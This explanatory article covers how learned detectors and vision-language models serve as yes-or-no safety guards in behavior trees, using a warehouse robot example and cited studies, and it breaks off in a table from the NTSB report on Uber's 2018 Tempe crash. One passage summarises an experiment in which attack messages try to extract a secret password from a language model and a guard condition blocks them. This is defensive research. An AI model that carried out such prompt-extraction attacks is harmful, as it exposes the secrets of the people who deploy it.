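# Learned perception in behavior tree safety guards

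## Safety guards in a behavior tree

A behavior tree is a tree-shaped control program for a robot or software agent. The leaves are things the program can do or check, and the inner nodes choose which leaf runs next, many times a second. The format comes from video games and later spread to robotics. *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (Colledanchise and Natale, 2021) lists Boston Dynamics' kit for programming its Spot robot among the products that use it, along with the navigation software of ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System, a common software base for robots). *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a recent use. A safety rule in a behavior tree often pairs a condition with a protective action, such as "if a person is in the way, stop." If a trained image detector checks the condition and overlooks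 the person, the protective action doesn't run and the rest of the program continues as usual.

Take a robot that carries goods across a warehouse floor on which people also walk. Its tree has five nodes:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── PersonInZone?   (condition)
│   └── Stop            (action)
└── Deliver             (action)
```

PersonInZone? is a *condition node*, a leaf that tests a condition in the world, in this case whether somebody is inside a marked zone in front of the robot. Stop and Deliver are *action nodes*, leaves that command the motors. The fallback and the sequence only determine which leaves run.

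### Two ticks of the warehouse tree

The root of a behavior tree sends a signal called a *tick* down the tree at a fixed rate. A node runs only while it receives ticks, and it answers each one by returning a status to its parent. SUCCESS means an action has finished or a condition is true. FAILURE means an action cannot finish or a condition is false. RUNNING means an action is still under way.

A *sequence* ticks its children from left to right (top to bottom in the diagram) as long as they return SUCCESS. At the first FAILURE or RUNNING, it stops and returns that status to its parent. A *fallback*, also called a selector, moves to the next child only after a FAILURE and stops at the first SUCCESS or RUNNING. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017), the standard textbook, gives both rules in a few lines of pseudocode.

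Suppose the zone is empty. The fallback ticks the sequence, which ticks PersonInZone?. The condition returns FAILURE, which means only that its statement is false, not that an error has occurred. The sequence then returns FAILURE without ticking Stop, so the fallback ticks its second child, Deliver. Deliver drives the robot a little further along its route and returns RUNNING. The fallback returns RUNNING too, and the tick ends.

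By a later tick, a worker has stepped into the zone. PersonInZone? returns SUCCESS, so the sequence ticks Stop, which brakes and holds the wheels and returns RUNNING. The sequence passes RUNNING to the fallback, which ends its round without ticking Deliver. An action must stop when it no longer receives ticks, so the delivery halts.

This depends on what Stop returns. Colledanchise and Ögren's *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems* describes a tree of the same shape, in which the last action runs if either the condition or the protective action returns FAILURE. If Stop reported a brake fault by returning FAILURE, Deliver would therefore run while the worker was still in front of the robot. The designer has to write Stop so that it never returns FAILURE.

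### Why the safety check comes first

The order of a node's children sets their priority in a behavior tree. If the designer swapped the two children of the fallback, Deliver would receive the tick first and return RUNNING, which would end the round. PersonInZone? would receive no tick until a delivery failed, so the robot would drive without checking for a person in the zone.

A safety check in the leftmost position runs before anything else. *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (2018) applies this to autonomous underwater vehicles, whose trees check the vehicle's safety before any other task. This placement also makes the tree easier to maintain. Colledanchise and Ögren's paper on hybrid systems gives the example of a drone whose tree first guarantees an altitude above 1,000 feet and only then performs the mission. Programmers can rewrite and extend the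 mission part without risking a bug in the safety-critical part. *Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution* (2020) relies on the same separation for a robot that chooses many of its actions during the run. A battery check on the left overrides those choices when the charge gets low.

The textbook presents this as a design principle, under the heading of improving safety with sequences. Colledanchise and Ögren are concerned with robots that can do something irreversible, such as falling down a staircase and hurting someone, but their worked example is a robot that must not run out of battery. The designer joins two parts in a sequence. The left part keeps the battery charged, and the right part is the main task, which runs only while the charge is above 20 per cent. The tree then guarantees that the robot never runs out of battery, provided that the main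 task keeps it close enough to the charging station for 20 per cent to cover the trip back, a condition the tree does not enforce.

The textbook points out a flaw in the first version of the battery tree. The robot charges to just over 20 per cent, sets off, falls back to 20 per cent and stops to charge again, possibly switching rapidly between the two. Control engineers call this chattering. The fix is to change the condition so that once the robot starts charging, it continues until the battery is full. The warehouse robot could also chatter if a worker stood at the edge of the zone.

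The battery check and PersonInZone? are *guards*, condition nodes whose result determines whether a protective or risky action runs. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, for any leaf that only checks a condition. The *safety branch* is the part of the tree that carries out the protective action, which in the warehouse is the sequence that ends in Stop. PersonInZone? is a *hazard guard* because its SUCCESS starts the safety branch, while the battery check is a *clearance guard* because its SUCCESS permits the main task.

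### Interrupting a delivery in progress

A three-minute delivery at ten ticks a second returns RUNNING about 1,800 times. The stop can interrupt it because the fallback starts again from its first child on every tick, even while Deliver is running. The textbook illustrates this with a robot carrying a ball to a bin. If someone takes the ball out of its gripper and puts it on the floor, the condition that checks whether the ball is close returns FAILURE at the next tick, ticks no longer reach the action of approaching the bin, and the robot turns back to the ball. A behavior tree needs no explicit link between the two activities because each tick starts from the root. In a state machine, the older way of writing such programs, each step starts from the previous state, so the programmer has to define that transition by hand.

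How soon the robot stops depends on the tick rate. *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (Isla, 2005) gives a minimum of 30 updates a second for that game's characters, while Game AI Pro's *The Behavior Tree Starter Kit* reports that many games update each tree on every other frame or five times a second. A robot driving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 5 centimetres between checks at 30 ticks a second and 30 centimetres at five. Slow nodes lengthen the interval because, as Colledanchise and Natale explain, the tick waits for each node to return before it moves on. They also warn that the designer must make sure an interrupted action ends safely. Their example is a walking robot that puts both feet on the ground when the tree aborts its walk. A delivery robot would need to brake without tipping its load.

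Designers can switch off the re-checking by using nodes *with memory*, which record which children have finished and skip them on later ticks. This saves computation, but the textbook recommends it only where no unexpected event can undo what the skipped children achieved, such as on an undisturbed production line.

In the warehouse tree, memory would be harmful in either the fallback or the sequence. A fallback with memory would register the FAILURE of the safety branch once, at the start of the delivery, and send every later tick straight to Deliver, so the robot would not stop for a worker who entered the zone partway through. In a sequence with memory, once Stop had returned RUNNING, later ticks would go straight to Stop without rechecking the zone, and the robot would stand still long after the worker had left.

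Software libraries differ in what a plain "fallback" node does. In the documentation that ROS hosts for BehaviorTree.CPP, a C++ library, the node named FallbackNode does not tick earlier children again while a later one is RUNNING. If a programmer built the textbook's warehouse tree with that node, the robot would check for people only once per delivery. The warehouse tree needs the variant named ReactiveFallback, which ROS documents separately and which ticks the children in order from the first each time.

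### Two answers and no third

A condition node returns only SUCCESS or FAILURE, never RUNNING. The textbook's table of node types states this rule, and *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) follows it.

In the formal model, every tree has a return function *r*(*x*) that assigns one of the three statuses to each state *x* of the system. The states that yield RUNNING form the tree's running region, and Colledanchise and Ögren define a condition as a tree whose running region is empty. Every state is therefore in either the condition's success region or its failure region.

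A guard in a standard behavior tree returns either SUCCESS or FAILURE, so it has no value for "unknown". RUNNING means "still working", not "unsure", although *Task Planning with Belief Behavior Trees* (Safronov, Colledanchise and Natale, 2020) uses it to mean "unsure" in a non-standard extension. In a standard tree, a guard with a smeared camera lens must still return SUCCESS or FAILURE.

### Exact state in a game, estimated state on a robot

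Two answers were usually enough for the programs in which behavior trees developed. Halo 2, a shooter released in 2004, controlled its characters with a structure of about 50 behaviors, and Isla reports that the most common way of choosing among them was a prioritized list. The first behavior on the list that can run does so, and a higher one can interrupt it on a later tick. The warehouse tree follows the same pattern.

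The textbook gives an even closer example, a behavior tree for Pac-Man, the arcade game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If the condition Ghost Close is true, Pac-Man avoids the ghosts. Otherwise, it eats pills. The game program places the ghosts, so it has their exact coordinates. Ghost Close only compares stored numbers, so it is wrong only if the program has a bug.

Games do not always use this advantage. In Halo 2, each character had its own record of where its targets were, separate from the true state of the game, and a filter kept the character from seeing through walls. The record could become inaccurate, which the developers wanted because players enjoy opponents they can trick or surprise. The true positions were still in memory, though.

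A robot has no such memory to consult. Colledanchise and Natale note that game characters act in a virtual environment that is usually known, while robots act in a physical one that is not. The function *r*(*x*) takes the state itself as its argument, which for the warehouse robot includes the worker's actual position. The robot's software must estimate that position from a camera image or a laser scan. According to Safronov and colleagues, this is made harder by poor light, sensor noise, and doors, furniture and other objects that block the view. Determining whether a shape behind a pallet is a person is much harder than the textbook's example of checking a battery, whose charge is one number that the robot can measure with a gauge.

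Researchers also use behavior trees to specify tasks for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and reward. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) computes the reward from such a tree and subtracts a penalty that grows with the extent of each safety violation. In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026), the tree's leaves output rewards and restrict which actions the agent may try. The program evaluates their conditions on the environment's own state, much as a game does.

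### Misses and false alarms

Once a guard works from an estimate, its answer and the facts can come apart. A *miss* occurs when a hazard is present and the guard answers as if it were not. A *false alarm* is the reverse: no hazard is present and the guard answers as if there were one. For the warehouse tree the four combinations are these:

| | PersonInZone? returns SUCCESS | PersonInZone? returns FAILURE |
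|---|---|---|
| Person in the zone | The robot stops | Miss: the robot keeps delivering |
| Nobody in the zone | False alarm: the robot stops | The robot keeps delivering |

A false alarm delays work in the warehouse, while a miss can lead to a worker being injured. A miss by PersonInZone? is a false negative. If the guard is "zone clear?" instead, the same mistake is a false positive, because the guard returns SUCCESS when it should return FAILURE. The robot drives on in both cases.

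## How a learned detector becomes a yes-or-no condition

The robot's software converts a trained detector's numerical output into the SUCCESS or FAILURE that a condition node returns. It does this in several steps, each of which discards information and can cause a miss.

### One frame from camera to status

Suppose a worker is crouching in the warehouse zone, half hidden by a pallet. The camera takes a picture and the software processes it like this (the figures are made up):

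```
0.00 s   camera       one image
0.05 s   network      pallet 0.93, person 0.41
0.05 s   threshold    "person" needs 0.50, so no person
0.06 s   blackboard   person_in_zone = false
0.10 s   next tick    PersonInZone? returns FAILURE
```

The robot keeps delivering.

The image shows the worker's head and one shoulder, but not what is behind the pallet, outside the camera's view, or happening before or after the exposure.

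The network has learned from labelled pictures to turn an image into a list of objects. It can only name the classes it was trained on, so an unfamiliar object may be missing from the list or appear under the wrong name. The network could also list a worker carrying a large carton as "carton". The later steps use only the list, so they cannot recover what it leaves out.

Each entry on the list has a confidence score. A score of 0.41 for "person" means that 41 per cent of shapes with that score are people only if the detector has good *calibration*, meaning that its scores match how often it is right.

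The threshold then turns the score into yes or no. Scores of 0.41 and 0.01 both become "no", although the first might have been a reason to slow down. A threshold of 0.40 would have detected this worker but caused more false alarms elsewhere.

The result goes onto the *blackboard*, the memory that all nodes of the tree share. *BehaVerify* (2026), which presents a tool for verifying behavior trees, defines a condition as a test on variables of the blackboard or the environment. A blackboard variable keeps its value until the program overwrites it. If the camera freezes while `person_in_zone` is false, the variable stays false. The condition cannot detect that the value is old unless the programmer also stored the time of the picture.

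At the next tick, PersonInZone? reads the variable and returns FAILURE. It would return FAILURE whether the zone was empty, the detector had given a half-hidden worker a score of 0.41, or the camera had stopped working an hour earlier.

### Classifiers, object detectors and vision-language models

The most direct learned condition is a classifier trained for a single statement, such as "a person is in the zone". It takes an image and outputs one score. The designer has to collect a separate set of labelled images for each statement. Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) note in *ViPlan* that such specialized models used to be the only way to connect camera images to a planner that works with true-or-false statements.

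Other systems use a general object detector and add a rule in ordinary code. For PersonInZone?, the rule might check whether the lower edge of a "person" box falls inside a marked area of the floor. The designer can then move the zone without retraining the detector. The software in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* has ready-made rules of this type. One succeeds when the distance between two tracked positions is between a minimum and a maximum, and another succeeds when the robot's hand is inside a given sphere.

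*A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models* (Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues, 2025) derives relations between objects in a similar way. One network finds the objects, a second outlines and tracks them, and the software estimates their positions and records whether one is "on" or "inside" another. In the peg-in-hole task, "on" means the attempt failed and "inside" means it succeeded. A rule like this can be wrong because the detector made a mistake or because the estimated position is slightly off. An error of a few centimetres can change "inside" to "on" or place a worker outside the zone when they are in it.

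The rule also has to give a meaning to an empty list. Kelley (2024), in *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents*, introduced Dendron, a Python library for building such agents, and used it to program an inspector of bus stops and street signs. A detector writes the class, position and confidence of each object to the blackboard. If it has found something, a vision-language model examines the marked image and recommends for or against maintenance. If it has found nothing, the tree treats the scene as clean, so a shelter too badly smashed to be recognized would pass inspection. (In the evaluation, the program skipped such images instead.)

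Kelley's inspection program was right on 94 per cent of about 300 photographs, but it flagged only 84 per cent of the sites that needed work. The overall figure is higher because about two-thirds of the photographs showed sound infrastructure, which the program classified correctly 98.5 per cent of the time. Transit officials preferred missed repairs to false alarms, since a false alarm sends out a repair crew for nothing. A guard that protects people would need to miss fewer hazards, even if it raised more false alarms.

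A *vision-language model* takes an image and text and produces text, so the designer can write the condition as a sentence and needs no training pictures. Merler and colleagues use templates that turn the planner's statement `(holding bowl)` into the question "Is the agent holding a bowl?" Alongside its geometric rules, the humanoid software has a condition node that sends a question to a language model.

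The software must still convert the model's text into a status. Dendron's node for this, CompletionCondition, gives the model a question and a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no. It picks the answer that the model rates most probable, however small its lead. A function written by the designer maps that answer to SUCCESS or FAILURE.

The set of answers can cause errors. If "computer" is on the list but "PC" is not, the model may put much of its probability on "PC", and a worse answer from the list can score highest. Kelley reports that choosing the answers carefully avoids this.

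### A guard for a password

Kelley also used CompletionCondition as a safety guard in a program with no robot. The program's instructions contained a password and told a language model not to reveal it. Kelley tried 120 attack messages on six small open models. Without a guard, the models kept the password secret in 23 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

Kelley then added a condition that runs before the model replies: "Is the user asking for the prompt or the password?" The tree runs an action for unsafe messages if the condition returns SUCCESS, and the model replies as usual if it returns FAILURE. Like the warehouse tree, this one has a hazard guard, a protective action and normal work. When the same model checked the condition and wrote the replies, the secret stayed safe in 96 to 100 per cent of attacks.

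That test contained only attacks, so it could not show false alarms. In a separate test that mixed attacks with harmless messages, one of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, separated the two little better than chance, yet it stopped every attack when it acted as its own guard. A guard that answered "yes" to every message would also have stopped every attack, but Kelley does not explain the discrepancy. Kelley also used the model that had separated the messages best as the guard for the other five. Four of them kept the secret at least 95 per cent of the time, but the fifth kept it only 56 per cent of the time, down from 97.5 per cent when it had guarded itself.

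### GPT-4o as the condition in a café robot

Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning*, applied the idea to a physical robot. A user describes a job in ordinary language, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a behavior tree for it, including the wording of the visual conditions. The tree can include two types of visual check, VisualCheck and GoalCheck. VisualCheck tests a sentence such as "cup contains liquid" against the robot's current view, immediately after the preceding action. GoalCheck first drives the robot to a named place, for instance back to the table to see whether any cups remain.

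When the tree reaches one of these nodes, the software puts the sentence into a fixed prompt and sends it to GPT-4o with the camera image. The prompt describes the model as a helper for visually impaired users and a five-time world champion "in this game". It requires a Yes or No answer with a one-sentence reason, and has no option for "cannot tell".

In one example, GPT-4o answered No, with the explanation that the cup looked empty except for some residue at the bottom. The residue made this case less clear than a clean cup, but the tree branches only on Yes or No, and a clean cup would also have produced a No.

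For the main experiment, the researchers placed two cups on a table, one with coffee in it and one empty. A two-armed robot had to throw both away, first pouring any liquid into a container. In all ten trials, GPT-4o produced a valid tree and the robot threw away both cups. The robot chose the correct branch in eight trials. In the other two, GPT-4o mistook an empty cup with slight coffee stains for one that contained liquid, so the robot tried to pour from it. Wake and colleagues attribute both errors to the model's image recognition, because nothing blocked the view and a person could have answered correctly from the same picture.

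With ten trials, the true rate of correct branching could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Both errors were harmless. The opposite mistake, which would have dropped a full cup of coffee into the bin, did not occur, but ten trials are too few to show how often it would. The experiment was an early demonstration that a free-text condition can steer a real robot, and it used a model that is now several generations old.

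### Later tests of the same idea

Two months after Wake's paper, Ahmad and colleagues reported a much better result with GPT-4o. Their system checks the conditions of each robot skill before and after it runs, using two camera views and the list of relations between objects. It detected the failure in all 16 recorded cases, each repeated ten times, and raised no false alarm in runs without a failure.

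The list of relations contributed more to the success rate than the images did. The rate was still 95 per cent without images, but fell to about 91 per cent without the list. The model therefore relied heavily on what a detector had already identified, and Ahmad and colleagues caution that the 95 per cent depends on an accurate list. They also call for harder tests, since the cases came from three tabletop tasks.

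Unfamiliar objects are a harder test. *TrySee* (Hofele, Trapp and colleagues, 2026) asked a vision-language model whether a robot's last step had achieved its goal. The tasks involved computer parts, crop species, customers' faces, cockpit controls and radiator heat meters. On its own, the model was right 50.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Written descriptions of the objects raised this only to 54.4 per cent. Accuracy reached 91.2 per cent when the model also received object names and coloured outlines, and could request just the ones it needed. The cockpit, with its many similar controls, remained the hardest at 80.5 per cent.

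In four of the five tasks, the researchers had prepared the names and outlines by hand, so detector errors could not affect the results. The radiator-meter task used a real robot and a detector trained on only 181 labelled examples, and there the model was right 97.3 per cent of the time. The main model in these tests, LLaVA-OneVision, dates from 2024. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the coin-toss result does not show how well current models perform.

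In *From Dialogue to Execution*, Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini the role that GPT-4o had in the café. Their robot puts replica fruit into a blender, and after each action Gemini compares images from before and after it to evaluate a condition such as IsStrawberryInBlender. If the condition returns FAILURE, the robot tries again, and after three failed attempts it calls for staff. The check matters because the robot got the strawberry into the blender in only three of ten test attempts.

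Suzuki and colleagues point out that a wrong FAILURE wastes at most the remaining attempts, while a wrong SUCCESS sends the tree on to the next step with the fruit still on the table, and nothing limits the consequences. They therefore recommend returning FAILURE when the model is uncertain. This suits a condition whose SUCCESS lets the robot proceed, but the same rule would be dangerous for PersonInZone?, where FAILURE lets the robot drive on. Suzuki and colleagues did not measure how often Gemini's answers were wrong.

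Merler and colleagues tested what happens when a whole plan depends on such answers. Their planner solved 46 per cent of block-stacking tasks, in which the camera showed everything relevant, but only 5 per cent of tasks in a simulated household, where the robot saw only part of the scene at a time. Models that chose actions directly, without answering yes-or-no questions for a planner, solved 34 per cent of the household tasks. Merler and colleagues attribute the gap partly to compounding wrong answers. If each answer is independently right 95 per cent of the time and a task needs 20 of them, all 20 will be right in only about 36 per cent of attempts.

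### When the answer takes seconds

*Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (2026) describes a condition node as one that returns its status instantly. A battery gauge can do this almost instantly, but a large model cannot. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) measured how long vision-language models took to choose a route for a sidewalk robot from a camera image. The median was 1.7 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 8.1 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash and 16.6 seconds for GPT-5 Mini. The robot's control program runs 5 to 20 times a second. A behavior tree running at ten ticks a second would tick 81 times during Gemini 3 Flash's median response time.

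A tree can handle this delay by *blocking*, which means the condition holds up the tick until the answer arrives. No other node runs during that time, so the tree also can't respond to a low battery or a press of the cancel button. If the motors keep following their last command, the robot drives with no guard working until the tick resumes.

The alternative is for the condition to read an earlier answer so that the tick can continue. *BehaVerify* gives the usual rule that a node waiting for a long calculation immediately returns RUNNING to avoid blocking the tree. A condition node cannot return RUNNING, so the designer has an action node or a separate program query the model and write the result to the blackboard for the condition to read.

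Take the warehouse robot driving at 1.5 metres per second with a model that needs two seconds. The camera takes a picture of an empty zone, and a moment later a worker steps in front of the robot. When the answer "no person" arrives, the robot has travelled 3 metres since the picture. If the software takes its next picture only then, the old answer stays on the blackboard for another two seconds. By the time the model reports the worker, the robot has covered 6 metres. The same arithmetic for other answer times gives:

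| Time per answer | Distance travelled when the answer arrives | Distance travelled before the next answer replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (a fast detector) | 0.08 m | 0.15 m |
| 1.7 s (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) | 2.6 m | 5.1 m |
| 2 s | 3 m | 6 m |
| 8.1 s (Gemini 3 Flash) | 12 m | 24 m |

Sending pictures more often improves only the last column. Peng and colleagues send one every second without waiting for earlier replies. If the model takes two seconds to reply, an answer would be at most about three seconds old, or 4.5 metres of travel, but never less than two seconds old.

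Their robot can tolerate this because the slow model does not have to prevent collisions. A fast planner proposes routes that avoid obstacles, and the model only supplies a preference among them. That preference is weighted by exp(−Δ*t*/*τ*), where Δ*t* is its age and *τ* is typically 3 to 5 seconds, so a two-second-old preference counts for 51 to 67 per cent as much as a fresh one. In simulation, the robot still succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs with delays of five seconds. When it simply held to the model's last choice, its success rate collapsed once the delay exceeded two seconds.

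A yes-or-no guard cannot give an old answer partial weight, such as 60 per cent. The nearest equivalent is to set an expiry time on the stored value, and the designer then has to decide what the guard returns after that time.

The café robot largely avoids the problem by running its checks between actions. Hofele and colleagues also take new pictures when each action starts, because objects may have moved while the model was computing. They recommend their system for settings that change mainly between actions. In a warehouse, people move around while the robot is acting, so a check that runs only before and after a delivery would not stop the robot for a worker who walks in during the delivery.

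### Fast guards around a slow model

*BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) keeps its slow language model out of the guards. The model runs on board a four-legged Spot robot and chooses the next skill, such as driving to an object or photographing it. Each skill is a fixed behavior tree that the model can start but not alter. While the skill runs, its guards check on every tick for a cancellation, a time-out and any condition specific to that skill, without calling the model. If any check fails, the tree interrupts the skill and sends the motor controller a stop command.

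The researchers interrupted the moving robot nine times. The commanded speed fell to zero after a median of 19 milliseconds, while the model's next action came 3.2 to 3.9 seconds after an interruption or time-out. At the warehouse robot's speed, a robot would travel 3 centimetres in the first interval and about 5 or 6 metres in the second, excluding braking distance.

The tests of these guards covered operator interruptions, time-outs, simulated low battery levels and a rule that the robot must survey its surroundings before pressing a button. However, none required recognizing anything in an image, and the 19 milliseconds started only after the robot's software accepted the intervention. The same system's skills for interpreting images made mistakes. On the real robot, the model misread a small clock face and reported the wrong time. In simulation, two skills gave conflicting results about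 whether a wallet was visible in the same picture. If a programmer used one of these skills as a guard, the tree could still react within milliseconds of a new result, but that result might be wrong or several seconds old.

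## What a missed detection does to the safety branch

When the detector misses a worker, the warehouse tree does what it would do if the zone were empty, so no node reports an error and the robot keeps driving.

### A miss, node by node

The crouching worker's score of 0.41 fell below the threshold of 0.50, so PersonInZone? reads `person_in_zone = false` from the blackboard and returns FAILURE. The sequence therefore fails without ticking Stop, and the fallback ticks Deliver, which drives on and returns RUNNING.

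Each of these steps follows the rules that Colledanchise and Ögren give for the node types. The mistake happened before the tick began, when the software wrote "false" to the blackboard. A log of the tick would look like this:

| Node | Zone empty | Worker missed |
|---|---|---|
| PersonInZone? | FAILURE | FAILURE |
| Stop | not ticked | not ticked |
| Sequence | FAILURE | FAILURE |
| Deliver | RUNNING | RUNNING |
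| Fallback | RUNNING | RUNNING |

Searching the log for FAILURE would not help find a missed detection, because even a three-minute delivery through an empty warehouse produces 3,600 FAILURE entries, at ten ticks a second and two entries per tick.

Many other faults change the log. If a wheel jams, Deliver returns FAILURE, and because both children of the fallback have now failed, the root returns FAILURE too. A supervising program can detect that and call a technician. A missed detection changes none of the statuses, because they depend only on the values that the nodes read, and those values are the same for an empty zone and a missed worker. An alarm based only on the statuses therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

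A miss can also end a stop that has already begun. Suppose a worker stands in the zone and the detector gives scores of 0.56, 0.53 and 0.47 on three successive ticks. Stop holds the wheels for the first two. On the third, PersonInZone? returns FAILURE, Stop receives no tick and has to end, and Deliver starts driving the robot towards the worker. The log shows the switch from Stop to Deliver, but it would show the same switch if the worker had walked out of the zone.

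### Records that would reveal a miss

To find misses, the designer has to store something that differs between an empty zone and a missed worker.

The easiest addition to the log is the highest "person" score in the zone at each tick, even when it is below the threshold. The log would then show 0.41 for the crouching worker and perhaps 0.01 for bare floor. An engineer could review the scores just below the threshold, though some would turn out to come from coats on hooks. This doesn't help if the network produced no "person" entry, as with the worker whose carton it labelled "carton".

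A stored image lets somebody check afterwards what was in front of the camera, regardless of what the network detected. Storing one image per tick would produce 1,800 per delivery, so a designer might keep only a random sample and the images from the seconds before each hard stop or collision. The random sample matters because it can include misses that hurt nobody, which trigger no hard stop.

A second sensor can reveal a miss while it is happening. If a laser scanner measures an object in the zone and the camera software detects no person, the program can record the disagreement. The object may be a pallet, so the disagreement does not prove a miss, but the engineer then knows which images to check first. The second result has to be independent of the camera, because another program reading the same image could miss the same half-hidden worker.

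### The same robot with a clearance guard

The designer could also write the tree the other way round, so that the robot needs permission to drive:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── ZoneClear?      (condition)
│   └── Deliver         (action)
└── Stop                (action)
```

If ZoneClear? returns SUCCESS, the sequence ticks Deliver and the robot drives. If it returns FAILURE, the sequence also fails and the fallback ticks Stop. The check still comes before any movement. As in the first tree, the sequence must be memoryless.

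This tree runs Stop when everything else has failed, whereas the first tree ran Deliver. If Deliver returns FAILURE because a wheel has jammed, the fallback ticks Stop. If Stop returns FAILURE because of a brake fault, the whole tree fails without ticking Deliver. In the first tree, the same brake fault would have started the delivery with a worker in front of the robot.

A miss lets the robot drive in both trees, but the trees can differ when there are no data, for example because the camera has failed. What happens then depends on how the software computes "clear":

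| | PersonInZone? | ZoneClear?, from positive evidence | ZoneClear?, as NOT person-detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person correctly detected | SUCCESS: stops | FAILURE: stops | FAILURE: stops |
| Miss | FAILURE: drives | SUCCESS: drives | SUCCESS: drives |
| False alarm | SUCCESS: stops | FAILURE: stops | FAILURE: stops |
| No data | FAILURE: drives | FAILURE: stops | SUCCESS: drives |

The entries for "no data" assume that a failed camera leaves the detector's list of objects empty. A programmer can override this with a default value.

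### When "clear" only means "no person detected"

The quickest way to build ZoneClear? is to reuse the person detector and reverse its answer. Behavior trees have a standard node for this, the *invert* decorator, which has one child and swaps its SUCCESS and FAILURE. In ordinary code it takes one extra line:

```
person_in_zone = any(d.label == "person" and d.score >= 0.5
                     and in_zone(d) for d in detections)
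zone_clear     = not person_in_zone
```

If the camera fails and `detections` is empty, `person_in_zone` is false and `zone_clear` is true, so the robot drives, as it did with the hazard guard. As long as neither action fails, the two trees choose the same action for every list of detections, so renaming the condition has not made it safer. The tree in Kelley's bus-stop inspector likewise treated an empty list of objects as a clean scene.

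Positive evidence is a measurement that reads "clear" only if the sensor has seen that the space is empty. For example, the software could divide the floor of the zone into 40 patches and report "clear" only if it recognizes bare floor in all 40 in a recent picture. If the camera dies, the software recognizes no bare floor and doesn't give permission to drive.

The check can still pass wrongly if it is written in Python as `all(patch.is_floor for patch in patches)`, which is true for an empty list because no patch breaks the rule. The programmer has to count the patches and compare the result with 40.

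With this version of ZoneClear?, the robot would stop for the crouching worker without having to recognize a person. The pallet and the worker hide part of the floor, so some patches are missing and the condition returns FAILURE. The same would happen with an unfamiliar object or a person the network labels "carton".

This change would cause many unnecessary stops. The robot would also halt for the pallet alone, a puddle that the software doesn't recognize as floor, or a scrap of cardboard. In a busy warehouse, staff might soon ask for a smaller zone or a looser rule. The software can also still miss people. If it mistakes a worker's grey overalls for concrete, ZoneClear? returns SUCCESS.

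### Which way to err

Sometimes the camera works but the evidence is weak. Suzuki and colleagues' rule for their smoothie robot is to return FAILURE when uncertain. This assumes that a wrong FAILURE has minor consequences, while those of a wrong SUCCESS are "bounded by nothing".

A wrong FAILURE does little harm here because each action may take at most 20 seconds and the tree allows only three attempts. If the strawberry is already in the blender and the condition wrongly returns FAILURE, the robot wastes up to 40 seconds on retries and perhaps takes up a person's time as well. The harm is also small only if repeating the action is safe, which it would not be for a robot that dispenses medicine.

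Retries make a wrong SUCCESS more likely because each failed attempt gives the condition another chance to be wrong. The robot succeeds in 3 out of 10 attempts and can try three times. If the condition is always right, the strawberry gets into the blender in 66 per cent of runs, and the tree calls for staff in the other 34 per cent. If the condition wrongly returns SUCCESS after one in ten failed attempts (an invented figure), the strawberry gets into the blender in 61 per cent of runs, the tree calls for staff in 25 per cent, and the robot carries on without the strawberry in 14 per cent.

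Suzuki and colleagues estimate that the robot would complete the whole task in about 34 per cent of runs. They did not measure the condition's errors separately. The estimate uses only the success rates of the actions, so it assumes that the condition returns FAILURE after every failed attempt.

The rule "return FAILURE when uncertain" also works for ZoneClear?, but PersonInZone? has to return SUCCESS when uncertain. Applying the rule to every condition in a tree would make the hazard guards more dangerous, even though it would make the clearance guards safer. A rule that works for both is to return whichever status leads to the protective action.

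The warehouse robot also lacks the limit that makes a wrong FAILURE a minor problem in the smoothie task, so a dirty lens could leave it standing in an aisle all afternoon. Putting a time limit on Stop to prevent this would be a serious mistake in the tree with the hazard guard. The textbook describes a decorator that returns FAILURE if its child is still RUNNING after a set number of seconds. If that limit were a minute, Stop would time out, the sequence would return FAILURE, and the fallback would tick Deliver even with the worker still in the zone.

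In the tree with the clearance guard, the designer can put the time limit on Stop and add a third child, CallStaff, to the right of Stop. When Stop times out, the fallback ticks CallStaff, and Deliver still cannot run. CallStaff must keep the brakes on, because Stop no longer receives ticks.

### Uber's test vehicle in Tempe, 2018

Investigators have documented two road accidents in which a perception error caused the vehicle to omit a protective response or make the wrong one. Neither vehicle is known to have used a behavior tree, so the guards named below restate each vehicle's logic in behavior tree terms.

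On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, obtained the vehicle's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software classified the woman as the SUV approached at about 44 mph (71 km/h):

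| Seconds before impact | Classification | In the SUV's path? | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no | none |
| 5.2 | other | no | none |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | vehicle, then alternating with other | no | none |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | bicycle | no | none |
| 1.5 | other | partly | plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | yes | holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | yes | warning sound and plan for a gradual slowdown |

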